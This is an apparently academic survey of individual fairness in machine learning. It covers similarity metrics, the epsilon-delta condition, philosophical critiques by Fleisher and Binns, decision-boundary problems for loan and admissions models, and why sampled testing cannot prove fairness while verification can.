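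It begins with a reference applicant, r. The arbiter's answers to questions of the form "which of these two is closer to r?" are enough to sort all the applicants by their distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people in the sorted list, and the procedure fills in the rest to within a chosen precision α. For any two applicants x and y, the estimated distance is

dᵣ(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

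A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, but sorting the applicants takes only about 10,000 comparisons. The number of numerical answers needed grows far more slowly than the number of applicants.

If the distances from r are exact, the estimate is never too large, by the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route). Any pair truly within ε is therefore also within ε according to the estimate, so a model that meets the epsilon-delta condition under the estimated metric also meets it under the true one. If rounding can make an estimate too large by up to α, testing the model at ε + α restores the guarantee.

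Underestimating distances can make the fairness condition too strict. Two applicants who are equally far from the reference applicant r get an estimated distance of zero, although the true distance between them could be up to twice their distance from r. Ilvento reduces this problem by using several reference applicants and taking the largest estimate for each pair.

Real judgements of similarity may not obey the triangle inequality, as *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) points out. Suppose an arbiter puts a and b at distance 0.1, b and c at 0.1, and a and c at 0.5. With a as the reference applicant, Ilvento's estimate for b and c is 0.4, which is four times too large, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness* avoids the problem by training models on human feedback without assuming any metric.

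Yes-or-no judgements do not have this problem, and a single epsilon-delta condition needs nothing more. If people only say which pairs are similar, a metric that fits their answers always exists, provided that similarity is mutual and everyone is similar to themselves. One such metric, with ε = 1, places each person at distance 0 from themselves, 1 from anyone else similar to them and 2 from everyone else. The triangle inequality holds because no distance is more than 2 and any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2.

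EXPLORE, one of the two methods that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, learns from such yes-or-no answers. It assumes that the probability of a "yes" is 2/(1 + exp(D)), where D is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two people's embeddings. The probability is 1 when D = 0, about 0.54 when D = 1 and about 0.09 when D = 3. EXPLORE then chooses the matrix S that makes the recorded answers most likely.

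The other method, FACE, starts from groups of examples that a model should treat alike. It assumes that the differences within a group come mainly from protected attributes, so it finds the directions in which the group varies most and ignores differences along them when measuring similarity. If group members also differ in relevant ways, FACE discards that information too. EXPLORE is more robust to inconsistent data but makes less use of large groups.

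Mukherjee and colleagues tried both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and are known to absorb stereotypes from text. They trained FACE on 1,200 popular baby names in New York City, reasoning that a model that screens résumés should treat all names alike. They trained EXPLORE on pairs of these names as examples of comparable words, and on pairs of positive and negative words as examples of words that are not comparable.

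They then measured how much more closely European-American names were associated with pleasant words than African-American names were. In one version of the test, the effect size was 1.36 under ordinary distance, 0.62 under EXPLORE and 0.33 under FACE with 50 directions removed. The harmless association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness remained strong. Each method made five of seven unwanted associations statistically insignificant. Neither did so for the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female terms, probably because the training examples contained names but no other gendered words.

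In another experiment, on census data, they used a rule instead of human judges. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite gender and both earned more than $50,000, or both earned less. This rule measures similarity by actual earnings. If employers underpay women, a woman who earns $45,000 and an equally qualified man who earns $55,000 count as incomparable, and the metric reproduces the discrimination. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) instead collected people's judgements on the COMPAS task of predicting reoffending and fitted metrics to them, assuming that people's answers reflect a metric they already hold.

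### Is the condition sufficient for fairness, or necessary?

Fleisher uses the example of a system that rejects every college applicant to conclude that individual fairness is not sufficient for fairness. The epsilon-delta condition is also insufficient, because it depends only on the size of the differences between scores. Replacing every score f(x) with 1 − f(x) leaves δmax(ε) unchanged at every ε, but turns a model that favours reliable borrowers into one that favours defaulters.

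The condition also does not require that dissimilar people be treated differently. Ilvento gives the example of a tax that charges the richest and the poorest the same rate and the middle class a different rate, which most people would consider unfair. Such a requirement is hard to add. If three people are all equally far apart and only two decisions are possible, at least two of them must get the same decision, so the decisions cannot reflect the distances.

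A defender of individual fairness can reply that rejecting everyone is bad or unjust but not unfair, since nobody does worse than anyone else. Fleisher anticipates this reply and gives several answers. On John Rawls's influential account, justice is fairness, so the two are hard to separate. Many philosophers also think that fair treatment must be justifiable to the person who receives it, and a rejected student who complained of unfairness would not seem to be misusing the word. Finally, if fairness permits treatment that is plainly wrong, it matters less whether a model is fair.

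The reply has some merit, because comparative complaints need different evidence from other complaints. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that fairness notions should be based on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. A violating pair meets both requirements, since anyone can examine the two applications and their scores. The student rejected along with everyone else has no such pair to point to, so a test for violating pairs will not detect that wrong, whatever it should be called. Showing it takes a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the student could do the course.

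Fleisher accepts that individual fairness may be necessary for fairness in many cases, and he treats a clear violation as evidence of unfairness. But a minimum driving age violates individual fairness if the metric measures age in days, and few people think it unfair.

Binns raises a different difficulty, drawing on another passage in which Aristotle says that general rules cannot settle some questions about human conduct. Legal theorists call the corresponding ideal individualised justice, which requires a decision-maker to consider each case on its own particulars. A model that satisfies individual fairness still gives the same result to everyone with the same description, so Binns regards individual fairness as a kind of generalisation about very small groups.

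In one of Ilvento's examples, two students' records both show a year away from school, but one student was ill and the other was suspended. If the form has no space for the reason, any model must treat them identically, even though fairness may require treating them differently. The condition applies to descriptions of people, so it can be necessary for treating people fairly only to the extent that the descriptions include what matters about them.

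### The judgements that go into the metric

Fleisher's most important objection is that individual fairness is circular as a definition of fairness. It needs a metric that reflects relevant differences, and deciding which differences are relevant requires judging which ones it would be fair to take into account. Someone must therefore know a good deal about what is fair before applying the definition.

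Fleisher gives the example of two universities. One trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success well, because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, and its model learns to do the same. Both models use race, and each treats similar people similarly under some metric. He thinks the first practice is clearly worse, but the idea of similarity cannot explain why.

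Binns reaches a related conclusion by asking what causes the differences in the data. Suppose an admissions panel believes that adversity lowers group A applicants' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, by an average of 100 points. It can use a metric that treats an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. A panel that attributes the gap to personal choices would compare the raw scores.

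A small calculation shows how much the worst-case gap depends on the similarity metric. One model's output rises by 0.05 for every 100 SAT points. A second model does the same after adding 100 points to the scores of group A members. With ε = 10 points, the gaps are as follows.

| Model | δmax, raw metric | δmax, adjusted metric |
|---|---|---|
| Uses raw SAT scores | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| Adds 100 points for group A | 0.055 | 0.005 |

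At δ = 0.02, each model is fair under one metric and unfair under the other. Further testing cannot settle which result to accept, because the panels disagree about what causes the gap and what the university owes the affected applicants.

The same applies to credit. Binns imagines a bank that finds its clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so women have more late payments on record. The bank could correct for this in the similarity metric. A man who then lost a loan to a woman with a worse raw record could not appeal to individual fairness unless he disputed the bank's reasons for the correction.

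The sensitive-subspace metric does not allow such corrections. It ignores group membership, so a model that adds points for one group gives different scores to applicants at distance zero from each other. Fleisher objects to metrics of this kind because they rule out affirmative action in advance. They also defeat a main purpose of *Fairness Through Awareness*, which was to let a classifier use protected attributes where fairness requires it.

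Defenders have answered the charge of circularity in several ways. For example, Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, interprets the metric in the original proposal as something that society sets and revises in the manner of Rawls, so the judgements come from a public procedure instead of from the definition.

Another reply is that the metric collects many separate judgements about fairness and the condition applies them consistently. Fleisher finds this promising, but he notes that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that individual fairness defines fairness. He makes a similar point about reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The method might justify accepting individual fairness as a principle, but many justified principles are not definitions.

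To test a model, it is enough for the metric to collect moral judgements about which people count as similar. The test does not have to show that those judgements are right. A proof that the model is fair under a given metric therefore has no more moral authority than the metric itself.

### Biased judges

If people supply the judgements, their prejudices may enter the metric. Researchers who rely on human arbiters hope that individual mistakes will cancel out across a large group. Fleisher replies that this works only for random errors, and that psychologists have found systematic biases that people are often unaware of. Suppose 100 judges all overestimate the distance between black and white applicants by 0.1, and each also makes a random error of typical size 0.2. Averaging their answers reduces the typical random error to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.1. With ε = 0.05, a black applicant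 and a white applicant who are identical in every relevant respect would no longer count as similar, and the definition would not limit how differently the model could treat them.

Fleisher wrote in 2021 that he knew of no explicit discussion of implicit bias among researchers who learn metrics, but Ilvento had suggested a check for it. The arbiter first states whether a sensitive feature should affect a particular judgement. If it should not, other arbiters assess the same applicants with that feature removed or changed, and a different result signals a problem. Ilvento does not claim that this check would remove all bias, and it would miss a proxy that nobody thought to remove. Fleisher recommends checking group statistics as well, because a bias too small to notice in any one pair may be obvious in the approval rates.

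Judges also disagree, and the rule for combining their answers is itself a moral choice. Ilvento suggests using either the smallest or the largest distance that any judge gives for a pair. Under the smallest-distance rule, a pair is similar if at least one judge thinks so, so the model has to satisfy the most demanding judge for every pair. The largest distance makes a pair similar only if all the judges agree, which lets one prejudiced judge remove protection from an applicant. The smallest distance seems safer where the main concern is discrimination, although a judge who sees no relevant differences between anyone would then force the model to treat everyone the same.

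### Applicants who do not fit on one scale

Fleisher's last objection is that some decisions have no correct metric. An accurate metric has to combine all the values that matter to the decision. He argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If a decision involves such values, no single number can express how similar two applicants are.

His example is an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. Everyone agrees that her application has improved, but the committee still cannot decide.

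Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire before the retake and C⁺ Claire after it. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that d(A, B) = d(A, C) and d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺). But Claire's improvement brings her closer to the ideal, so d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C). The two equalities imply d(A, C⁺) = d(A, C), so no assignment of numbers satisfies all three statements.

The argument is weak where it infers equality from indecision. A walker who cannot tell which of two hills is higher need not conclude that they are exactly the same height. The argument also derives similarity from closeness to an ideal, which a metric for individual fairness does not need to do because it compares applicants directly with each other.

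The epsilon-delta condition works better here than the original Lipschitz condition because it needs only yes-or-no answers. The committee can count Bridget as similar to Claire both before and after the retake, and decide separately whether 20 points are enough to distinguish the two versions of Claire. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarities. He finds the idea promising but points out that it would constrain treatment less, because a ranking does not show how large the differences are. Yes-or-no answers do not show this either, so they can determine whether a model passes at one ε but cannot support a meaningful curve of δmax over many values of ε.

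Part of the objection still holds, because the committee may have no good answer to whether a volunteer and a science prizewinner are similar. The model will score them both anyway, so someone has to decide whether their scores may differ by more than δ. Fleisher notes that group measures avoid this question because they only require assigning people to groups.

### Who should set the metric

Dwork and colleagues wanted someone other than the decision-maker to choose the metric, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They assumed it would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. Ideally, it would reflect who is truly similar for the task, but where that is unknown, they would accept the best approximation that society can agree on. They also accepted deliberate adjustments, such as the points that some admissions offices add to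 disadvantaged students' test scores.

Dwork and colleagues distrusted the company doing the classifying, so their framework does not let it decide for itself which people count as alike. The company can still choose its own goals. Using the same metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit. Dwork and colleagues also argued that businesses already use metrics without announcing them, for example in credit scores, and that these metrics should be public.

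Regulators have not supplied many metrics since. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks. Dwork and colleagues had suggested that a possible starting point in medicine was a system that finds similar heart patients. Fleisher doubts this would help much, because a measure of medical similarity is unlikely to include the necessary judgements about fairness.

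If outsiders choose the metric, someone must also decide who those outsiders are. Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of these arbiters, and whether arbiters should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves both questions to public debate. Binns questions whether some decision-makers should have the power to use such models at all, even if they make the right assumptions about discrimination.

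Publishing a metric helps only if people can understand it. A refused applicant can read a list of thresholds and argue that £1,000 is too small a difference in income to matter. But a Mahalanobis matrix for 40 features has 820 distinct entries, and few applicants could say which of them is wrong. Ilvento expects people to agree more easily about specific cases than about general principles. A regulator could therefore publish the formula with a few hundred pairs of invented applicants who are similar under the metric, and invite objections to those pairs.

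## Scores, labels and the decision boundary

The toy loan model is fair at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2 when judged by its scores, but an applicant receives a label, either approval or refusal. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, two labels differ by either 0 or 1. Any δ below 1 is therefore equivalent to δ = 0, and similar applicants must get the same label, a requirement that hardly any useful model can meet.

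### The boundary argument

Suppose that the input space X is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and that any small enough change to any feature produces a similar input under the metric. Suppose also that the model approves some possible applicant p and refuses another, q. Then for every ε > 0, some pair of similar applicants gets different labels.

If X contains the straight line from p to q, we can prove this by dividing the line into steps of length at most ε. The label is an approval at p and a refusal at q, so it changes on at least one step. The applicants at the two ends of that step are similar, but only one of them gets the loan.

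A connected space may not contain that straight line, so in general we have to prove that a walk exists. Let R be the set of inputs that a walk from p can reach in finitely many steps of at most ε. If z is in R, every input close enough to z is also in R, because it is one more step away. If z is outside R, every input close enough to z is also outside R, since otherwise one more step would reach z. A connected space cannot be split into two nonempty sets that both have this property. R contains p, so R must be all of X, including q.

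In the toy model with a = 0, lowering capacity from 0.90 to 0.30 takes 60 steps of 0.01, and the label changes between 0.53 and 0.52. With ε = 0.0001, the applicants with capacities 0.5250 and 0.5249 form a violating pair.

So with δ = 0 on labels, only constant models, which approve everyone or refuse everyone, pass the test. The proof does not depend on how the model works. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) likewise calls violations "inevitable" in models built from decision trees once the decision boundary depends on continuous attributes. On labels, δmax(ε) is 1 at every positive ε for every non-constant model, so the test cannot distinguish a careful lender's model from one that decides by surname.

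The argument depends on its assumptions, but the problem is hard to avoid by relaxing them. Recording income in whole pounds makes X disconnected, but the same walk is still possible if ε is £1,000. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* shows that letting applicants improve their applications only moves the jump when the cut-off is fixed. An applicant just within reach of the cut-off makes the effort and gets the loan, while one slightly further back decides the effort isn't worthwhile and doesn't get it.

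*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes an exception. Many networks compute a separate score for each label and choose the label with the highest score. If two labels tie exactly throughout a strip at least ε wide, and the definition accepts either label in a tie, a non-constant model can pass. Wurm constructs such a function but thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

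### Fair scores, unequal approvals

The condition can instead be applied to scores, which can change gradually. But if the lender compares the score with a cut-off, the tolerance on scores does not carry over to approvals.

When a = 0, the toy model's score of 0.2 + 12(x − 0.50) reaches the lender's cut-off of 0.5 at x = 0.525. When a = 1, the score is 0.05 higher and reaches the cut-off at about x = 0.5208.

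| Repayment capacity x | Score and decision, a = 0 | Score and decision, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 0.380, refused | 0.430, refused |
| 0.523 | 0.476, refused | 0.526, approved |
| 0.530 | 0.560, approved | 0.610, approved |

Between the two cut-offs, the protected attribute alone determines who gets a loan, even though the scores there differ by 0.05, a quarter of the permitted tolerance.

If applicants' capacities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 0.4% of them fall between the toy model's two cut-offs. A model with a smaller worst-case score gap can be much less fair in its approvals. The score 0.2 + 0.6x + 0.05a has a worst-case gap of only 0.056 at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.17 for the toy model, but its cut-offs are 0.5 and about 0.417, so the protected attribute decides the outcome for about 8% of applicants.

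A guarantee on scores protects the decisions of applicants whose scores are far from the cut-off. If a model is fair at (ε, δ) and an applicant's score is more than δ above 0.5, every similar applicant scores above 0.5 and also gets the loan. Likewise, if an applicant's score is more than δ below 0.5, every similar applicant is also refused. In the toy model at ε = 0.01, this covers everyone with a score above 0.67 or below 0.33.

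### Why the post-processing result does not help

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues observe that a fair randomised classifier remains fair after any further processing of its outcomes, even random processing. This seems to contradict the points above, because taking a cut-off looks like further processing.

In the advertising example, a fair network draws each visitor's market segment by lottery, and the credit card company processes the result further by choosing a card for that segment. A visitor's chance of seeing a particular card is the sum of the chances of the segments that lead to it. If two visitors' lotteries over segments are within 0.06 of each other in total variation, their lotteries over cards are too. The company's rule uses only the segment drawn, not the probabilities.

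Applying a cut-off to the probabilities can turn a small difference between two applicants into a large one. Suppose their approval chances are 0.47 and 0.53. If a lender draws each decision at random with these chances, the applicants' distributions over decisions stay 0.06 apart, whatever happens to the decisions afterwards. If the lender instead approves anyone whose chance is above 0.5, the first applicant is certain to be refused and the second is certain to be approved, so the distance becomes 1.

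Treating the score as the outcome does not bring the cut-off under the theorem's guarantee. Each applicant then receives their own score with certainty, and two distributions that are certain to produce different results are at total variation distance 1, even if the results are 0.47 and 0.53. The classifier therefore fails the theorem's premise that similar applicants are treated fairly.

### Comparing people who differ only in protected attributes

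If every other feature must match exactly, the walk in the proof cannot start, and a non-constant model can pass with δ = 0. The toy model fails because the term 0.05a makes its two cut-offs differ, and it would pass without that term.

A classifier can pass an individual fairness check, but it is not guaranteed to. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) defines individual fairness as sensitive features having no influence on predictions. It reports a verification run in which 19 classifiers failed, six remained undecided and none passed.

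The drawback is that this version does not cover near matches. An applicant refused at 0.5249 has no grounds for complaint about one approved at 0.5251, and a model can satisfy the condition while relying on a proxy. Still, a lender with a fixed cut-off should at least meet this version, because it is achievable and a violation is hard to excuse.

The problem returns if numeric features may vary but other features, such as housing status, must match, because the boundary argument then applies within each combination of values for the matching features. A lender could approve all homeowners and refuse all tenants, but income could not affect any decision within either group. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier verification methods for this restriction.

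### Deciding by lottery

A lender can also approve each applicant with a probability equal to their score, as in the 2012 framework. At capacity 0.523, applicants then have a 47.6% or 52.6% chance of approval, depending on a. The fairness condition on scores becomes a condition on people's chances of getting a loan. But an applicant with a score of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being refused, and two people with identical applications can get different decisions.

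If the lender runs a separate lottery for each applicant, two applicants who both score 0.5 get different decisions half the time. Wu and colleagues study an alternative in which the lender draws one cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and uses it for everyone. Two applicants then get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their scores, which happens with probability equal to the difference between the scores. Fairness at (ε, δ) therefore carries over to the expected decisions.

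Drawing one random cut-off for all applicants makes the number of approvals unpredictable. If every applicant scored 0.5, the lender would approve either everyone or no one. The guarantee also holds only before the draw, because afterwards the lender has an ordinary fixed cut-off and the boundary argument applies again. Choosing among a few cut-offs is not enough either. If the lender picks one of 20 at random, applicants on either side of any one of them still differ by at least 5 percentage points in their chance of approval, however close their scores are.

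Wu and colleagues also propose a compromise that sorts applicants into random groups, with similar people usually together, and draws a cut-off for each group. In their example, the resulting rule has at least a three in four chance of giving the same decision to both applicants in at least 76% of pairs within distance 0.05.

A lender may prefer to draw the cut-off at random from a narrow range, so that strong applicants always succeed. But a narrower range turns small differences in score into larger differences in the chance of approval. With a cut-off drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, the two applicants at capacity 0.523 have chances of 38% and 63%, a gap five times as large as the gap in their scores. Giving everyone in that range the same 50% chance is worse, because the chance of approval then jumps from 0 to 50% at 0.4. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) shows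 that such schemes violate individual fairness at their thresholds even when the underlying score satisfies it.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* measures how much a random cut-off reduces accuracy. Its experiments limit how tightly the possible cut-offs can cluster and record F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. For each pair of people in the data, they also divide the difference in approval chance by the distance between the two people, and record the largest ratio. On data generated from the distribution of American credit scores, this ratio fell from 4.4 with a fixed cut-off to 0.1 under the strictest limit, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On data about law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587 under the mildest limit and to 0.545 under the strictest. The ratio of 4.4 understates the problem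 with a fixed cut-off because it covers only the people in the sample, and the ratio has no upper limit over all possible applicants.

### Requiring agreement only when a prediction is confident

Athavale and colleagues keep fixed labels but excuse disagreements near the boundary. The confidence of a prediction, conf(x), is the highest probability that the model assigns to any label. For a threshold κ (kappa), their condition is

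for all x, x' in X: if x and x' are similar and conf(x) > κ, then x and x' get the same label

For fairness, two people are similar if their protected attributes differ, every other numeric feature differs by at most its own tolerance, and every other categorical feature matches. If a similar pair gets opposite labels, only one of the two predictions has to be confident for the pair to count as a violation. An applicant with a borderline score can therefore be treated unfairly if the model confidently gives a similar applicant the opposite label.

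With two labels, this condition follows from the one on scores. A model that is fair at (ε, δ) satisfies it at κ = 0.5 + δ, by the earlier argument about people far from the cut-off. The toy model at ε = 0.01 satisfies it at κ = 0.67 but at no lower value, because an applicant with a = 0 and a score of 0.33 is similar to one with a = 1 and a score of 0.50, and only the second gets a loan.

Athavale and colleagues tested small networks, with up to 50 neurons, by running two copies of each network side by side. A network that classified German credit applicants was fair with respect to gender and age at every confidence above 0.5. Since confidence in a two-label network is never below 0.5, this covers every applicant except those for whom the two labels tie exactly.

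The results for COMPAS data, with three risk classes, were much worse. For ethnicity, the method could verify that the network was fair only at confidence above 0.999, and it found a violation at confidence 0.969. It could not decide between those values because it approximates the confidence. In the violation, the network was about 97% confident about one defendant but put a similar defendant of a different ethnicity in another class, so this was not a borderline case. For gender, the paper reports violations at all confidence levels.

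The condition's weakness is that a model can satisfy it by never being confident. If the toy lender replaces every score f with 0.5 + (f − 0.5)/10, its approvals and refusals stay the same, but its scores run only from 0.47 to 0.535. The model then passes at κ = 0.6 because no prediction reaches that confidence. The rescaling also reduces its worst-case gap on scores at ε = 0.01 from 0.17 to 0.017. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the confidence condition and regard it as a problem of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A regulator who uses either condition should therefore test calibration as well.

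Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, search for the lowest confidence at which a model is fair and then check that at least one input has confidence above it. This shows that the guarantee covers some input, but not that it covers many. Zhao and colleagues propose a more informative measure. Among inputs with confidence above κ, they estimate the share whose label stays the same under every permitted change.

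The condition exempts low-confidence cases, and how much this matters depends on what happens to them. Zhao and colleagues note that real decision processes often set them aside. If the lender instead applies its cut-off to everyone, the condition permits unequal treatment of the people whose outcomes are easiest to change.

### Leaving some applicants undecided

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already dealt with the boundary by adding a third label, ⊥, for "undecided". Under their definition, two inputs within distance ε of each other must get the same label unless at least one of them is labeled ⊥. Their network outputs ⊥ when the top label's score leads by so little that a small change to the input might give another label the highest score.

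The toy lender could do the same at ε = 0.01 by approving scores of 0.585 or more, refusing scores below 0.415 and leaving the rest undecided. The scores of an approved and a refused applicant would then differ by more than 0.17, the largest gap possible between similar applicants. Leino and colleagues point out that leaving everyone undecided also satisfies the definition, so any such guarantee has to be reported with the share of undecided cases.

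Someone must still decide about the people in the band. If a reviewer applies a fixed rule to the same application forms, the whole procedure still turns each form into an approval or a refusal, so the boundary argument applies again. Review can help if the reviewer asks for relevant information that the form leaves out, such as the reason for a gap in employment.

Leino and colleagues worked on image recognition and hoped that the undecided band would contain only inputs unlike any real image. A lender cannot expect this, because real applicants have repayment capacities all along the scale, including at the cut-off.

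## What "every pair" means: worst case against average case

A lender's actual applicants occupy only part of the input space X, but the epsilon-delta condition covers all of it, so one violating pair anywhere in X makes the model unfair. Proving a model unfair is much easier than proving it fair, because even a million passing pairs don't rule out a violation among the untested ones.

If X is small enough, a computer can try every pair. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions, one of them about a protected attribute, gives 524,288 pairs that differ only in the protected answer, which a computer can score quickly. With forty questions there are about 550 billion such pairs, and with even one real-valued feature there are infinitely many.

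### Four claims about the same model

People who call a model individually fair may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Fair on the training data | All similar people in the data get outputs within δ of each other |
| Fair on average | The mean output difference between similar people in a population is at most δ |
| Fair with high probability | A randomly drawn pair is a violating pair with probability at most α |
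| Fair for every pair | X contains no violating pair |

If a model is fair for every pair in X, the other three claims follow, because the training data and the population consist of inputs in X. The reverse does not hold. The toy loan model is a counterexample at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, where its worst-case gap of 0.17 means it is not fair for every pair.

Suppose all the lender's past customers have repayment capacities below 0.48 or above 0.57. The score is flat in both ranges, so similar customers' scores differ by at most 0.05, and the model is fair on the training data. Then two new applicants arrive. One has capacity 0.51 and a = 0 and scores 0.32, and the other has capacity 0.52 and a = 1 and scores 0.49. Rothblum and Yona similarly point out that if a small group happens to be missing from the training data, a classifier can discriminate against everyone in the group and still be perfectly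 fair on that data.

A stricter test compares each person in the data with every similar input, including inputs that match nobody in the data. *NNV3* (2026), which presents software for verifying neural networks, reports such a test on US census records. When only the sensitive attribute could change, the software proved fairness for 87–89% of the people tested, in under a second each. The percentage fell as ε grew. Each proof applies only to the person tested, so it doesn't guarantee fairness for the next applicant. The toy model would pass this stricter test too, since none of the lender's past customers is within 0.01 of the steep part of the score.

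An average can also hide a large worst-case gap. If we match each applicant who has a = 0 with one who has a = 1 and a capacity 0.01 higher, and every capacity is equally common, the toy model's mean score difference over these pairs is about 0.056. The model 0.2 + 0.6x + 0.05a gives a difference of exactly 0.056 for every pair. The two models have nearly the same average, but the toy model's worst-case gap is three times as large.

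Reducing an average can make the worst case worse. In *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025), Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues measured how much a model's score changes when someone's recorded race or sex changes and nothing else does. They then fitted a statistical distribution to the largest changes to estimate the biggest change to expect in a group of a given size. For a neural network that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, a standard method for reducing bias improved the average odds difference, which compares error rates between groups, from 0.05 to 0.02. But the estimated largest gain in score from changing recorded race rose from 0.16 to 0.95 among 2,000 white people, and from 0.47 to 0.81 among 2,000 black people.

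In these experiments, common methods for reducing bias made the worst case significantly worse 35% of the time. The experiments estimated the worst case from samples, so they could have missed a rarer and larger change.

A high probability of fairness has a similar weakness. In the toy model, about 5% of the matched pairs above have scores more than 0.1 apart, so a randomly drawn pair passes about 95% of the time. The lender could truthfully report that figure, but the failures are all among applicants on or next to the steep part of the score.

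### Why sampling cannot prove fairness

Suppose a tester draws a repayment capacity uniformly at random, scores it with a = 0 and with a = 1, and compares the two decisions. The decisions differ only when the capacity falls between the toy model's two cut-offs, which happens in about 0.42% of draws. If each draw has probability p of revealing a violation, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

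| Share of draws that reveal a violation | Number of tests | Probability that every test misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42% (the toy model) | 50 | 0.81 |
| 0.42% (the toy model) | 500 | 0.12 |
| one in a million | 50,000 | 0.95 |
| one in a million | 3,000,000 | 0.05 |

A tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of finding a violation. If n tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For 50,000 tests this limit is 0.006%, which is still about 66 million of the possible descriptions on a form with forty yes-or-no questions.

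More tests lower the limit but never bring it to zero. For any number of tests n, some models have violations in only one draw out of 100n, and n tests miss these at least 99% of the time. Such a model can be small and ordinary, since three ReLU units are enough to add a spike of any height and width to the toy model's score.

The share p also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If the toy lender's applicants all have capacities between 0.45 and 0.60, and every value in that range is equally common, the protected attribute decides the outcome for 2.8% of them instead of 0.42%. If none of this year's applicants falls between the two cut-offs, tests on their files will find no violations, but some of next year's applicants may fall there.

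Testing can prove that a model is fair if the tester also knows a limit on how much the score can change between tested points. The toy model's score never changes by more than 12 times the change in capacity. Suppose a tester scores every capacity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, for both values of a. Every applicant is within 0.0005 of a tested capacity, so rounding both members of a pair changes the difference between their scores by at most 0.012. If the two applicants are within 0.01 of each other, the tested inputs they round to are within 0.011, and the largest score difference between tested inputs that close is 0.182. The applicants' scores therefore differ by at most 0.194, so the model is fair at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.2.

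This took only 2,002 inputs because the toy model has one numeric feature. With ten such features, the same spacing would need about 10³⁰ inputs. Exact verifiers avoid this by analyzing whole regions of X at once.

John and colleagues compared random testing with verification on six models they had trained on German credit records. The protected attribute was a feature that combines sex and marital status. The random testing tool THEMIS drew 50,000 samples and found no violation in any model. The verifier found violating pairs in two models and proved that the other four had none.

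For one of the unfair models, the verifier found a violation in 9.5 seconds, while random testing found none in four minutes. Verification was not always faster, and two of the proofs took more than an hour each. But random testing found no violations in either the fair or the unfair models, so it could not tell them apart. If its samples were drawn independently, violations in the two unfair models are probably rarer than about 6 in 100,000.

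A rare violation can still involve a believable person. On US census records, the same researchers' verifier found a violating pair for a linear model that predicts income. One member of the pair is a 60-year-old married white man with a bachelor's degree who works eight hours a week in a professional job in the private sector. The model predicts that he earns at least $50,000 a year, but less than that if his race changes from "White" to "Other." Few people with such jobs work eight hours a week, but a semi-retired consultant might.

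### Searching for a violating pair

A tester trying to refute fairness can do better than draw inputs at random. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) run a network on one record and note whether each ReLU unit takes its zero or positive branch. They then use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values meeting a list of conditions, to search for a change in the protected attribute that would send the network down a different branch. They repeat this until the label changes or no untried branches remain.

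This search found violating pairs in 23 of 25 networks. Four of these networks used a bank's marketing data, and random sampling had estimated their violation rate at 0%. In each of the four, the search found pairs of customers who differed only in age but got different labels, although it took ten hours for one network.

Huang and colleagues also examined networks retrained with other researchers' methods for reducing bias. Retraining had cut the sampled rate of violations from 9.3% to between 1% and 2.6%, depending on the method. A version of the search that can vary several protected attributes at once found a violating pair in every retrained network.

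Like unsuccessful sampling, a search that finds no violating pair doesn't prove that a network is fair, unless the search has exhausted every branch. Huang and colleagues report all other unsuccessful searches as inconclusive. On one German credit network, their search started from 1,500 records and ran for more than 14 hours without finding a violating pair, but an older tool called Fairify found one. In a separate experiment, they cut every connection from the protected attribute in five networks, which guarantees fairness. Their tool could confirm this within half an hour for only two of the five.

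### When the metric itself comes from samples

In all these tests, the tester already knows which pairs count as similar. If people have to judge similarity one pair at a time, a learner sees distances only for the pairs they have judged. Kim and colleagues state that when those pairs are drawn at random and the learner makes no assumptions about the rest, no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

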